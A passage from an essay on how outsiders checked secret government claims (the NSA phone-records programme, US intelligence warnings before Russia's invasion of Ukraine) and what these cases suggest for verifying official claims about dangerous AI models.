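Lawmakers kept asking what the 54 cases were. Only 42 were plots, and most of the others involved helping terrorists, for example with money. Thirteen had a connection to the United States, and phone records had contributed to 12 of those. When senators asked where the records had been essential, the NSA's deputy director could offer one likely example, which did not involve a planned attack. Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, had sent about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. In October Senator Patrick Leahy, who had seen the classified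 list, got Alexander to agree that not all 54 cases were plots and not all had been foiled.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could read the secret files, published its report in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It thought the FBI might well have found Moalin without them. Two of the five members disagreed with much of the report and argued that the records were also useful for showing that a foreign plot had no American connection. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. In 2020, a federal appeals court that had read the classified record in Moalin's case rejected officials' suggestion that the programme had been important to the case.

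Officials had inflated the number by combining two programmes and counting any contribution as a success. Questioning exposed this in about four months, but only after a leak made the questions possible. If an official announces that secret tests have stopped, say, 12 dangerous AI releases, legislators could likewise ask how many of the models were really dangerous, which test found the danger, and whether the developer would have found it anyway. The oversight board would be well suited to check the answers if Congress widened its remit, but Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum.

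### The warnings about Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021, American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Officials briefed allies in private, then in early December gave reporters an unclassified document with satellite photographs. It said that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps early in 2022. Over the following weeks, the American and British governments released more intelligence, including a warning that Russia might stage a fake attack as a pretext.

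When US officials warned in early 2022 that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, they did not reveal their sources, and many people remembered the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons. On 3 February, a State Department spokesman said that Russia was planning to film a fake attack as a pretext for invasion. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence, the spokesman replied, in effect, that his own announcement was the declassified information. Lee's scepticism was reasonable, because a government's statement is not independent evidence that the statement is true.

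Outsiders could still check the part of the warning about the troop build-up. Private satellite companies photographed Russian camps near the border, and people in Russia and Belarus posted videos of tanks on trains. But the images could not show whether Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. French and German officials knew about the build-up and still doubted that he would attack. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began on 24 February, and had to leave by road.

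The warning that Russia would invade Ukraine was specific enough to be tested within 12 weeks, and the invasion confirmed it. Releasing part of the evidence also let others act before it began. Britain sent Ukraine anti-tank weapons in January, and Western governments prepared sanctions that they imposed within days of the attack. If Putin had called off the attack, though, officials could have said that their warning had deterred him, and sceptics could have said that he had never meant to invade.

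The same agencies also expected Russian forces to take Kyiv within days, but Ukraine held it. They knew where the troops were and what Putin intended, but not how well either army would fight. Similarly, an official may be right that an AI model can break into a test network but wrong about the damage that would follow its release.

### How far the cases apply to AI

Re-testing a commercial AI model is much easier than inspecting a foreign arsenal. Outsiders could correct a false claim about a commercial model within days if the speaker disclosed the task and the developer left the model and its safeguards unchanged. Neither condition held after the June suspension of Anthropic's models.

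An unreleased model is like the Soviet missile force before reconnaissance satellites could photograph it, because outsiders have only partial evidence. But the United States has more power over an American developer than it had over the Soviet government. Congress can subpoena the company, and officials could let a second team repeat the test, much as UN inspectors independently checked claims about Iraq's weapons.

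It may be harder to prove that a model lacks a dangerous skill than that a country lacks missiles. Satellites could eventually photograph most of the places where the Soviet Union might have put launchers, but testers cannot try every prompt and software tool. An official can always say that a better attempt might have succeeded, so some AI disputes may continue even after everyone has seen the evidence.

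Corrections to claims about AI also lose their value faster. If the time horizons METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would handle tasks nearly 60 times longer by the time the Senate finished an inquiry as slow as the one behind its 2004 report on Iraq.

These four cases don't show how often secret claims are false. They are known because the truth came out, and scandals attract more attention than quiet successes. Suppose officials make 100 secret claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. If half the false ones become famous but only one in 20 of the true ones does, the public hears about ten false claims and four true ones. About 71% of the famous claims are then false, although the real rate is 20%. The bias can also run the other way, because some false claims stay classified and the public never learns of them. For the same reason, the four years it took to correct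 the missile gap may not be unusually long, since a false claim from 1957 that is still secret has no correction date to compare it with.
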